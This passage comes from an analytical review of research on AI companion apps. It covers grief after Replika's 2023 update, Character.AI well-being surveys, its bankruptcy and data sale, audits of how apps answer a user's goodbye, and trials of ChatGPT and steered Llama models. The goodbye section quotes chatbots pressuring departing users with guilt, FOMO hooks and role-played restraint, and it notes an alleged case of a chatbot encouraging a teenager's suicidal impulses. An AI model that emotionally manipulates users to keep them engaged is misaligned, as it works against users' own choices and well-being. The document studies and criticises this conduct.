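Users may simply have been angry that a company had taken away something they had paid for. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, five times the number that mentioned mental health problems. There were about 43 sad posts a day and 30 angry ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, so recent lifetime subscribers had good reason to want refunds.

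However, the feature is hard to separate from the relationship. Subscribers pay partly to make the chatbot a partner or spouse, and roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it. When the chatbot refuses sex, a subscriber loses a paid function, and many users also described the refusal as a rejection. Some users who had never paid were apparently affected too, since they wrote that their Replika's personality had changed.

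De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of loss in a survey of 120 Replika users. Participants imagined that various things they used no longer existed, then rated out of 100 how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika (74.9) as at losing their favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than the app, a favourite car, a game character or a brand (46.6). They expected to mourn only a pet more (74.8). The difference in mourning between Replika and the brand was 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

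Participants expected to mourn the loss of Replika more than the loss of other products, but not to be more disappointed by it, which suggests that they did not see Replika as just another valued product. However, they were probably unusually loyal, because Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the app's official channels, and people are poor at predicting grief.

In one study, users felt closer to Replika than to anyone except a family member, which helps to explain why the loss might feel so personal. The 101 participants came from Reddit, and 72% had monthly subscriptions and 37% regarded Replika as their partner. They also rated it above a close friend for support and satisfaction. They felt about as close to colleagues as to brands, which suggests that many had few strong ties to other people. The ranking therefore may not apply to the average user.

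Two experiments then presented users of various companion apps with imaginary updates. In the first, with 320 participants, the companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some participants also learned that they could go back to the old version. In the second, with 302 participants, the update made the chatbot more capable.

| Imagined update | Mourning after the update (out of 100) | Mourning with no change |
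|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 8.5 |
| The companion turns cold, but the user can go back | 39.0 | 16.2 |
| The companion understands language better | 21.4 | 13.9 |
| The companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them | 40.0 | 13.9 |

In the first experiment, 77% of participants had no subscription, so anger over a paid feature can hardly explain the result. Whether the companion had changed accounted for about a third of the variation in mourning. Statistical analysis suggested that much of this effect came through identity discontinuity, De Freitas and colleagues' term for the sense that the companion was no longer the same one.

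The second experiment complicates this explanation. Participants who imagined that their companion's language skills had improved felt that its identity had changed more than those who imagined no update did (45.7 against 18.4), but they mourned only slightly more, by 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations for participants told that their companion was "deeply in love" with over 600 other people, which was not simply an improvement. A change of identity seems to cause serious grief mainly when it also damages the relationship.

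These experiments measured reactions to a few sentences, whereas *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined real events. It catalogued 30 changes to companions on 19 platforms and had enough data to analyse 19 of the changes. It compared about seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after the changes, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% after a change, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%.

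Distress rose more when the change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or intimate conversation. These changes were associated with a further 46% rise in the odds of suicidal expression (plausible range 10% to 91%) and a further 35% rise in the odds of expressing loneliness. The comparison group included the loss of an iPhone app and updates that made characters repetitive. Users complained about these too, but with fewer signs of distress.

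This comparison counts against the idea that any deterioration in a paid product would have had the same effect. Do and colleagues classed Replika's removal of erotic role-play as a disruption of the relationship because users lost that feature, so the comparison does not fully separate losing a companion from losing a feature. Grief-related language also became more positive in tone after these disruptions, the opposite of what a simple account of grief would predict. The catalogue contains disproportionately many changes that had caused visible protest, so the average effects may be higher than those of updates in general.

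The evidence supports both explanations for part of the reaction. Users often complained about money, which probably explains much of the anger. It does not explain why people who had paid nothing mourned, or why users mourned rather than just being disappointed.

### What the earlier satisfaction included

Ru distinguishes liking a kind of AI from caring about one particular AI. A user who likes the service may accept any companion that works equally well, but a user attached to a particular companion will not accept a replacement just because it has the same functions. Both kinds of user could have given Replika five stars in January 2023. The difference showed only when Luka changed the chatbot and some users said their companions were gone.

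Grief does not prove that users were wrong to be satisfied earlier, since people also grieve for friends who were good to them. But attachment exposes users to a loss that the company can cause at any time, and ratings from before the update could not reflect that loss. The company also cannot assume that praise for the old companion will apply to a new one, even if the new one is better by every technical measure.

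People can be attached in this way without believing the chatbot is a person, as the interviews with Soulmate users suggested. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people and surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. Users of both products formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

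Replika users in this study regarded AI more favourably overall than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and others confided in ChatGPT. This sample, like that of Maples and colleagues, excluded anyone who had stopped using their chatbot within a month.

### The partial reversal

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka allowed users who had joined before 1 February to return to their original Replikas, with erotic role-play restored. Newer users did not get this option. Italy continued its investigation, fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and, according to Boles, still bans the app.

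De Freitas and colleagues present the reversal as a response to the outcry. If they are right, the company acted on evidence that many existing users were distressed and wanted the old version back. This was a good reason to help them, but it was not evidence that the role-play had been good for them before February, and it had no bearing on the regulator's concern about minors. The cut-off date is consistent with users protesting the loss of either a companion or a feature they had paid for, since people who joined later had lost neither.

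In the first experiment with imagined updates, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by 0.44 standard deviations when the companion had turned cold, but participants still mourned much more than those whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, offering this option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Do and colleagues found a larger rise in expressions of loneliness when companies gave no practical help, such as access to an old model or a way to export conversations. Luka could have offered a way to save old conversations, or a farewell period, without deciding whether to keep erotic role-play.

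## Character.AI: heavy use, continued use and well-being over a year

Most studies of Replika users reached only people who were still using the app. A Stanford-led team surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and included people who had stopped using the app in the second survey. The researchers asked about well-being separately from use, so their results can show whether the customers who look best in a company's data are also doing well.

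### Heavy use and companionship

On Character.AI, people talk to characters that they or other users have created, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and supposed therapists. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. To measure well-being, six questions asked about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Another seven measured how intensively people used the app. Two asked how long they chatted each day and how many chatbots they could discuss private matters with. The other five asked whether chatting was part of their everyday life, whether it was part of their daily routine, whether they were proud of it, whether they felt out of touch without it,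 and whether they would be sorry if the characters disappeared.

Intensive users reported higher well-being than light users, which would reassure a company that surveyed its customers and sorted them by use. But people who used the characters mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than equally intensive users who came for entertainment, information or out of curiosity. The difference was 0.48, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. Among companionship users, more intensive use was also not associated with higher well-being. Adding the paper's coefficients gives a slope of about zero for them and 0.30 for everyone else.

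The contrast is sharper for self-disclosure, the willingness to confide in a chatbot. Those who confided more had clearly lower well-being among companionship users (about −0.30), but very slightly higher well-being among people with other main purposes (0.08). People who confide more in other people usually feel better, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that confiding may not help in the same way when the listener has nothing of its own to share. It is at least as likely that people in distress have more to confide. In the chat histories that 237 participants donated, 60.8% of highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

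The findings on intensity and disclosure also depend on a single question about a person's main purpose for using the chatbot. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, chose companionship. When the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with their chatbot, 51.0% counted as companionship users. This larger group also had lower well-being than other users, but neither intensity nor disclosure detectably widened the gap.

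People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and this use did not weaken the link between having few close ties and low well-being. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that intensive use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the paper's own regression, intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, and the association was stronger for people with fewer close ties.

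### Who was still using the app a year later

The follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), began with 1,182 users recruited in the same way. After an average of 12 months, 439 of them answered a second survey. Of these, 331 were still using the chatbots and 108 had stopped.

People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it (odds ratio 1.95, plausible range 1.45 to 2.64). Overall, about three people stayed for each one who left, so the odds of staying were about three to one. For someone whose use was roughly one standard deviation more intensive than average, the odds would be about six to one, which raises the chance of still using the app from 75% to 86%. Using the app mainly for companionship made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.03, plausible range 0.81 to 1.31), and neither did willingness to confide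 (odds ratio 0.85).

People who came for companionship did not stay longer, which is some evidence against the claim that attachment drives retention. But coming for companionship is different from being attached. Someone can try a companion and feel nothing, and someone who starts a fantasy adventure for fun can end up unable to face losing a character.

The intensity scale also partly measures attachment, since feeling out of touch without the characters and being sorry if they disappeared are close to distress at losing them. Because the analysis compared companionship users with others of the same intensity, any effect of attachment may be included in the 1.95. Habit could also produce that figure, since other items on the scale cover daily routine. The study therefore doesn't establish whether attachment keeps people on the app, but it is evidence against the simpler explanation that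 the people who stay are mainly those who came looking for a friend.

People's reasons for using the chatbots also changed over the year. Among the 331 people who kept using them, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the characters intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later, even after adjusting for their original purpose. A product team that labelled customers by their reason for signing up would miss this change.

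### A small link through time with other people

Zhang and colleagues then examined whether sustained use went with lower well-being, adjusting for how people had felt at the start. Intensity at the start predicted intensity a year later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.42. Intensity a year later went with lower well-being at that point, with a coefficient of −0.08, meaning that one standard deviation more intensity went with 0.08 standard deviations less well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path from early use to later well-being:

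$$0.42 \times (-0.08) \approx -0.03$$

That is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, too little for anyone to notice. The path coefficient was −0.02 both for self-disclosure and for companionship use judged from people's descriptions. It was −0.01 for self-rated companionship use, which was indistinguishable from zero. Well-being at the start predicted later well-being far better, with a coefficient of about 0.75.

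A second analysis added the time that people spent with others in person.

| Chatbot use at follow-up | Link with time spent with people | Path to well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

People who used chatbots more spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Reduced contact accounts for only about 30% of the total link between chatbot use and well-being, so the figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it mainly explains the link. The remaining links were no longer statistically significant, but they were still more than twice as large as the path through time with people.

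The study also cannot show that chatbot use reduced anyone's time with people or well-being. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside current use and current well-being. Someone who becomes depressed may see fewer friends, feel worse and chat more in the same month without the chatbot causing any of it. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. When the researchers simulated people's use between the surveys, its association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use came to resemble use at the start. This pattern is equally consistent with recent use lowering well-being and with unhappy people turning to chatbots. Only a trial with random assignment could separate these explanations.

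A small average effect also does not rule out serious harm, because the same coefficient could arise if most users were unaffected and a few became much worse off, or if the app helped some people while isolating others.

### Who answered the second survey

Only 37.1% of the original participants returned, largely because about 60% of them were no longer active on Prolific, the paid-survey website where the researchers had found them. Heavy users and people who were doing well at the start were also less likely to return, so they were underrepresented in the second survey. The odds of returning were multiplied by about 0.63 for each additional standard deviation of intensity and by about 0.73 for each additional standard deviation of well-being.

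This is the opposite of what one would expect in an app's own logs, where heavy users supply most of the data. The selection effect depends on how a company or researcher collects the answers. It can also make well-being appear to decline. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average covers all 1,182 people, while the second covers only those who returned, who tended to be less happy from the start.

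Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. This helps with differences that they had measured, but it cannot fully make up for reasons they never asked about. A similar problem affected the donated chats in the first study. According to its regression, heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate, while people who confided more were more likely to. (The accompanying text says the opposite about heavy users.)

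### Loneliness as a cause of use

The strongest evidence that unhappiness can come before chatbot use is from a study with four surveys instead of two. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which could mean seeking companionship but also asking for advice on a life decision.

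People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. These results are consistent with isolation and chatbot use each increasing the other.

The evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation is less secure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference by saying that a technology is more likely to change how isolated people feel than their settled view of their social lives. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the single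 question picked up passing moods and the broader measure gave the right result. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

They also checked whether upheavals such as a breakup or a move might explain the pattern. Social connection tended to be lower after breakups, but neither breakups nor other major events predicted more chatbot use. Smaller or slower changes in people's lives could still have affected both social connection and chatbot use.

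The better-supported half of the finding matters more for companies. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, use can rise because customers are having a bad few months, but on a product dashboard the rise would look like the result of a successful update. The company would then be counting its users' difficulties as evidence of satisfaction, even if chatbots never made anyone lonelier.

### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and sale

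Character.AI's engagement figures showed little sign of trouble, and about half of the adults in the first Stanford study had used the app for more than a year.

The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI over his death, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) connects this lawsuit with the company's restrictions on users under 18, which included a two-hour daily limit and an end to open-ended chats. The company introduced the restrictions in 2025 and called its steps "extraordinary", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2026 it outlined further measures, including help for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company that year.

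On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Its computing costs were high and few of its users paid. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a small news site, quotes their allegation that the company marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The states reserved their right to object but did not ask the court to rule on whether the allegation was true.

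In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned auction of users' chats, including those of minors. They pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed by then was a company formed a day before its bid, and that its $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

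The company says user data will move with the platform after the December sale, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The winning bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval, is roughly $1.60 per monthly user. Bankruptcy and legal risk would lower the price of any business, but heavy use had not made this one financially secure.

### Where the warnings came from

No public evidence shows that a rating, a retention figure or any other satisfaction signal led Character.AI to change its policies. The restrictions on minors reduced users and hours of chat, so an engagement target would have been a reason not to impose them. The pressure came from parents, courts and regulators, although no court ordered the 2025 restrictions and the company may have had its own reasons.

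The risk scores that Character.AI gave to flagged users may also have served as an internal warning. California's attorney general listed them among the data for sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). It is not publicly known what the scores measured, when the company began using them, or whether anyone compared them with engagement. They could have identified users in danger or users who broke the rules. Either way, they were separate from the data companies use to measure satisfaction.

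Satisfaction data would have been a poor way to detect the harm alleged in the lawsuits. Parents worried about a child's use of the app have no sessions of their own to rate. Deaths and other severe harms are also too rare to change an average across 20 million people. The Stanford surveys would have missed such rare harms too, and they included only adults, so their small coefficients are not evidence that the app was safe for teenagers.

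Users could report some of the less extreme harms when asked. The first Stanford survey included an open question about how the chatbots had negatively affected people's lives. Many saw no harm, and some described the app as a casual hobby. But one person wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore", and another wrote that depending on chatbots for emotional support made it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. Others said they had stayed up too late talking to a character. The survey took about ten minutes and each participant received $4, so a company with millions of users could have asked the same question.

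## Companion apps that respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure

The Stanford surveys could not show why intensive users stayed with Character.AI. De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied a much narrower question, which was why people keep talking to a chatbot after saying goodbye. A user who says goodbye intends to leave, so any further engagement is unplanned. The researchers recorded how companion apps respond to a goodbye, then ran three experiments to test whether these responses keep people talking and whether people enjoy it.

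### How six apps answered a goodbye

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, said goodbye before leaving a companion app. The share rose sharply after longer conversations, to over half on some apps, so the most involved users are also the most likely to see how the chatbot responds to a goodbye.

The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently classified each reply. The replies included six kinds of manipulation. The researchers wrote all 1,200 goodbyes themselves and sent them early in the conversation, so the audit shows how the apps respond to new users.

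| Type of reply | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an explanation | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | Offers something to stay for, such as a selfie | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user needs its permission to go, for instance by grabbing her arm | 13.4% |
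| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two types.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, gave none. The usual figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The researchers have also described the share as nearly half, but their counts do not support this. The latest summary of the work, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives the share as over one-third.

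The companies may not have wanted their chatbots to behave this way. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training for engagement, or from neither. People often say "You're leaving already?" to each other, and a model trained on human writing could easily have picked it up. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way.

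Two details of the audit fit poorly with the idea that companies had tuned these replies to keep people talking. FOMO replies were the most effective in the experiments, yet they followed only about 6% of goodbyes on the five apps. Chai, which had used reward models that favour longer conversations, had the lowest share of replies with emotional pressure among the five. The Chai result is weak evidence, since the researchers reached Chai through an automated interface that may not have selected replies as the app does. Flourish shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without emotional pressure, but one app is not enough to establish that its wellness focus is the reason.

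### How much longer people stayed

The researchers preregistered their experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first, 1,161 people from a paid online panel spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers then told participants in a message that their required time was over and asked them to say goodbye. Participants were randomly assigned to six groups. Jessie answered one group with a friendly farewell and each of the others with a different manipulative reply from the audit. The researchers left out replies that ignore the goodbye. Participants could then end the chat with a button or continue for up to ten minutes.

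All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell, after which participants stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. After the FOMO reply, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

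That last result is the source of the claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14-fold. The FOMO group sent about 3.4 more messages than the control group, which is over 14 times the control group's average of 0.23. The multiple is large because that average is so close to zero. The FOMO group stayed 82 seconds longer than the control group.

Part of this gain comes from the fact that a user who is told there is one more thing has to write back to learn what it is, whereas a friendly farewell needs no answer. An ordinary question, such as what the user is doing tonight, would have been a useful extra comparison because it also invites a reply, but without applying pressure.

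A second experiment, with 1,160 US adults, compared the FOMO reply with a neutral one after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The FOMO reply raised engagement just as much after five minutes as after fifteen. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune. The result matters for interpreting satisfaction data because engagement can rise this way before any attachment has had time to form. But fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of a year with a companion, and the experiments cannot show whether attachment makes the effect stronger.

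### Curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment

After the chat, participants in the first experiment rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, answering three questions each about enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate whether the reply changed each feeling and whether that feeling was associated with staying longer.

Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement after any of the five replies. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words after all of them, but none of the increase in time. The researchers interpret this to mean that annoyed people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot and then left. Curiosity helped explain the increase in all three measures after the FOMO reply. After the needy reply, it worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because neediness made people less interested in what Jessie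 would say next.

Guilt did not explain the effect, as the researchers had expected, because people mostly feel guilt towards those they are close to. The result is therefore weak evidence about attached users. Replika users who already feel guilty about neglecting their companion might react very differently to being told that it exists only for them.

The second experiment tested enjoyment more closely. Ratings are out of 100.

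| Feeling | Length of chat | After a neutral farewell | After the FOMO reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 5 minutes | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| Curiosity | 15 minutes | 52.5 | 67.7 |
| Enjoyment | 5 minutes | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Enjoyment | 15 minutes | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The FOMO reply made people more curious but did not change their enjoyment. This is good experimental evidence that engagement can rise without a rise in satisfaction. However, the enjoyment questions covered only whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun or pleasant, not whether the extra minutes had been worth it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares the experience to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep going to find out what comes next even if it doesn't feel good. The data don't fully support that comparison, because enjoyment was slightly above the midpoint in every group and the FOMO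 reply did not lower it.

Curiosity also explains less of the effect than summaries of the work suggest. In the second experiment, it accounted for about 6 or 7 extra seconds and 0.3 extra messages. If the total effect was similar to that in the first experiment, that is less than a tenth of it. For the number of words, curiosity's contribution was statistically significant only when the researchers left enjoyment out of the model, since the two ratings were highly correlated (0.74).

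Politeness may account for some of the remainder. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Participants answered politely in 42.8% of them, out of curiosity in 30.5%, and with discomfort or irritation in 14.8%. Even among those Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, 43.5% were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. The questionnaire didn't cover politeness, so its share of the effect is unknown.

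In 75.4% of these conversations, participants said again that they wanted to leave. Each of those messages would count as engagement in an app's logs, and training on a continuation label like Chai's would reward the chatbot replies that prompted them.

### What the tactics cost a company

Manipulation might still be bad business if it drives customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 US adults imagined using a companion app from a fictional company and read one exchange in which the user says goodbye. They then rated, out of 100, whether they would stop using the app, whether they would speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable.

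| Reply | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 45.6 | 35.5 | 58.0 |
| FOMO | 43.0 | 35.6 | 63.8 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 65.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 60.7 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 75.7 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 76.0 |

Restraint and emotional neglect produced worse results on every measure, and also made people more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond increased only the intention to quit and negative word of mouth. Premature exit increased only perceived liability. FOMO did not differ significantly from the neutral farewell on any measure, although it had kept people in the chat the longest.

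Participants were reacting to an imaginary app. The neutral farewell ("Okay. That's all for now") was so curt that its rating was nearly half the scale away from that of an app people would happily keep. A warmer farewell as the comparison might have made FOMO look worse. Attached users may also forgive a clingy companion more readily than these participants did, or even like the clinginess.

When asked directly, participants in the third experiment rated all five replies, including the FOMO one, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they didn't hold the FOMO reply against the company. De Freitas's comment to Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when it takes the form of FOMO is therefore slightly too strong. Noticing manipulation does seem to offer some protection. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk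 by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

### Why ratings miss the most effective tactic

Users can only rate what they notice. If a user stays another minute and a half to hear one more thing, and enjoys the chat just as much as she would have otherwise, she has no reason to lower her rating. She doesn't know when she would have left if the chatbot had simply said goodnight. Only the company can estimate that, using an A/B test in which the effect appears as a longer session.

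Suppose a company tests all five replies and drops any that lower its ratings or increase complaints. It would probably drop the needy and coercive ones. After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and compared it to abusive former partners. A company would notice that kind of reaction. But it would choose the FOMO reply, which would produce the longest sessions and no more complaints than an ordinary farewell. Checking engagement against ratings and complaints therefore removes only the manipulation that users resent.

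It is unclear whether a minute and a half matters. The researchers did not follow anyone after the session, so they cannot say whether people who get such replies every night sleep less, see fewer friends or trust the app less. They list repeated exposure, and its effects on adolescents and attached users, as topics for future research.

### An audit of five apps in Ireland and the UK

Companion apps have ways to keep users besides the chatbot's replies. *Playing Games with My Heart* examined the rest of the product in five apps available in the Irish and UK Google Play stores: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 the researchers signed up as new users, explored each app before and after paying, and noted what happened when they stayed away for 4 and 25 hours. They counted 276 dark patterns but disagreed about 23 of them, often over whether a design was a dark pattern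 or ordinary marketing. They counted designs whether or not anyone had meant them to work against users, so the total is not evidence of intent.

They also told each chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika and Linky asked why. HiWaifu sent a mildly reproachful message in which the character walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. One message per app is too few to show how common such replies are, but the test extends the earlier findings to four apps that De Freitas and his colleagues had not studied.

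Several of the other patterns directly affect satisfaction signals. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, so users may have returned to collect it. The researchers found the way to unsubscribe unclear on every app except Nomi, and someone who cannot work out how to cancel still counts as a paying customer. Paradot displayed an advertisement, presented as a third party's, for a scheme that paid people to post convincing praise of the app on social media. Paradot's role in the scheme is unclear.

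The walk-throughs were short and involved no ordinary users, so they show how the apps treat a newcomer but not how people fare after months of use. The researchers also searched a year of app-store reviews, 13,984 in total, for complaints that matched their findings. The differences between apps were similar in the reviews and the audit, although the researchers read only the 20 closest matches for each behaviour. Reviews can therefore reveal some manipulation. The quoted complaints about dark patterns concern hidden prices, missing features and subscriptions that people could not cancel, all of which users discover when they try to use what they paid for or stop paying.

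## Randomised trials that measured liking, dependence and well-being separately

The goodbye experiments lasted minutes, which is too short for anyone to grow attached to a chatbot or for their life to get better or worse. In longer trials, researchers can look for both. Random assignment also lets them separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who use it, which was not possible with the Character.AI surveys. If researchers ask about the product and the person's life separately, they can find out whether a chatbot that people like also helps them.

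### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked). Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

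In the October 2025 revision of the paper, neither the voice nor the subject had a significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot. The trial set only a minimum time for use, so this finding is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, and it has the same weakness as the Character.AI surveys.

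Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these associations were small, with coefficients of about 0.03 to 0.06, and that every participant used a chatbot. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a comparison group that had no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

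OpenAI's companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice was associated with better emotional well-being in the trial after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. If the engaging voice led lonely people to talk for longer, then among participants who talked for an hour a day, the voice group would contain a larger share of lonely people than the text group, making the comparison unfair. Comparing the groups as originally randomised avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant difference.

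Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use by running automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's real-time voice feature with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so these users would barely affect an average over all users.

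In a survey of both groups, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The selection effect could be large, because the 4,076 respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones. Still, OpenAI linked each answer to the user's account and could compare it with how that person used ChatGPT, a comparison few companies have published.

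Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with 149 people, in which researchers encouraged some to talk to a general chatbot about their lives and feelings for ten minutes a day. These participants grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also reported liking time with other people more as the weeks went on.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette she no longer enjoys. When wanting persists while liking declines, dependence may be developing.

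*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, applied this distinction to chatbots. The researchers needed versions of one chatbot that differed only in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, and added it to the activations at a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B:

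$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

Here $a$ is the original activations, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. At $\lambda = -1$ it was formal and distant, and at $\lambda = 0$ it was the ordinary model. Steering works better than a written instruction because users cannot easily override it. In simulated tests, asking for a different manner hardly changed how the strongly steered versions behaved, but greatly changed the behaviour of models given only written instructions.

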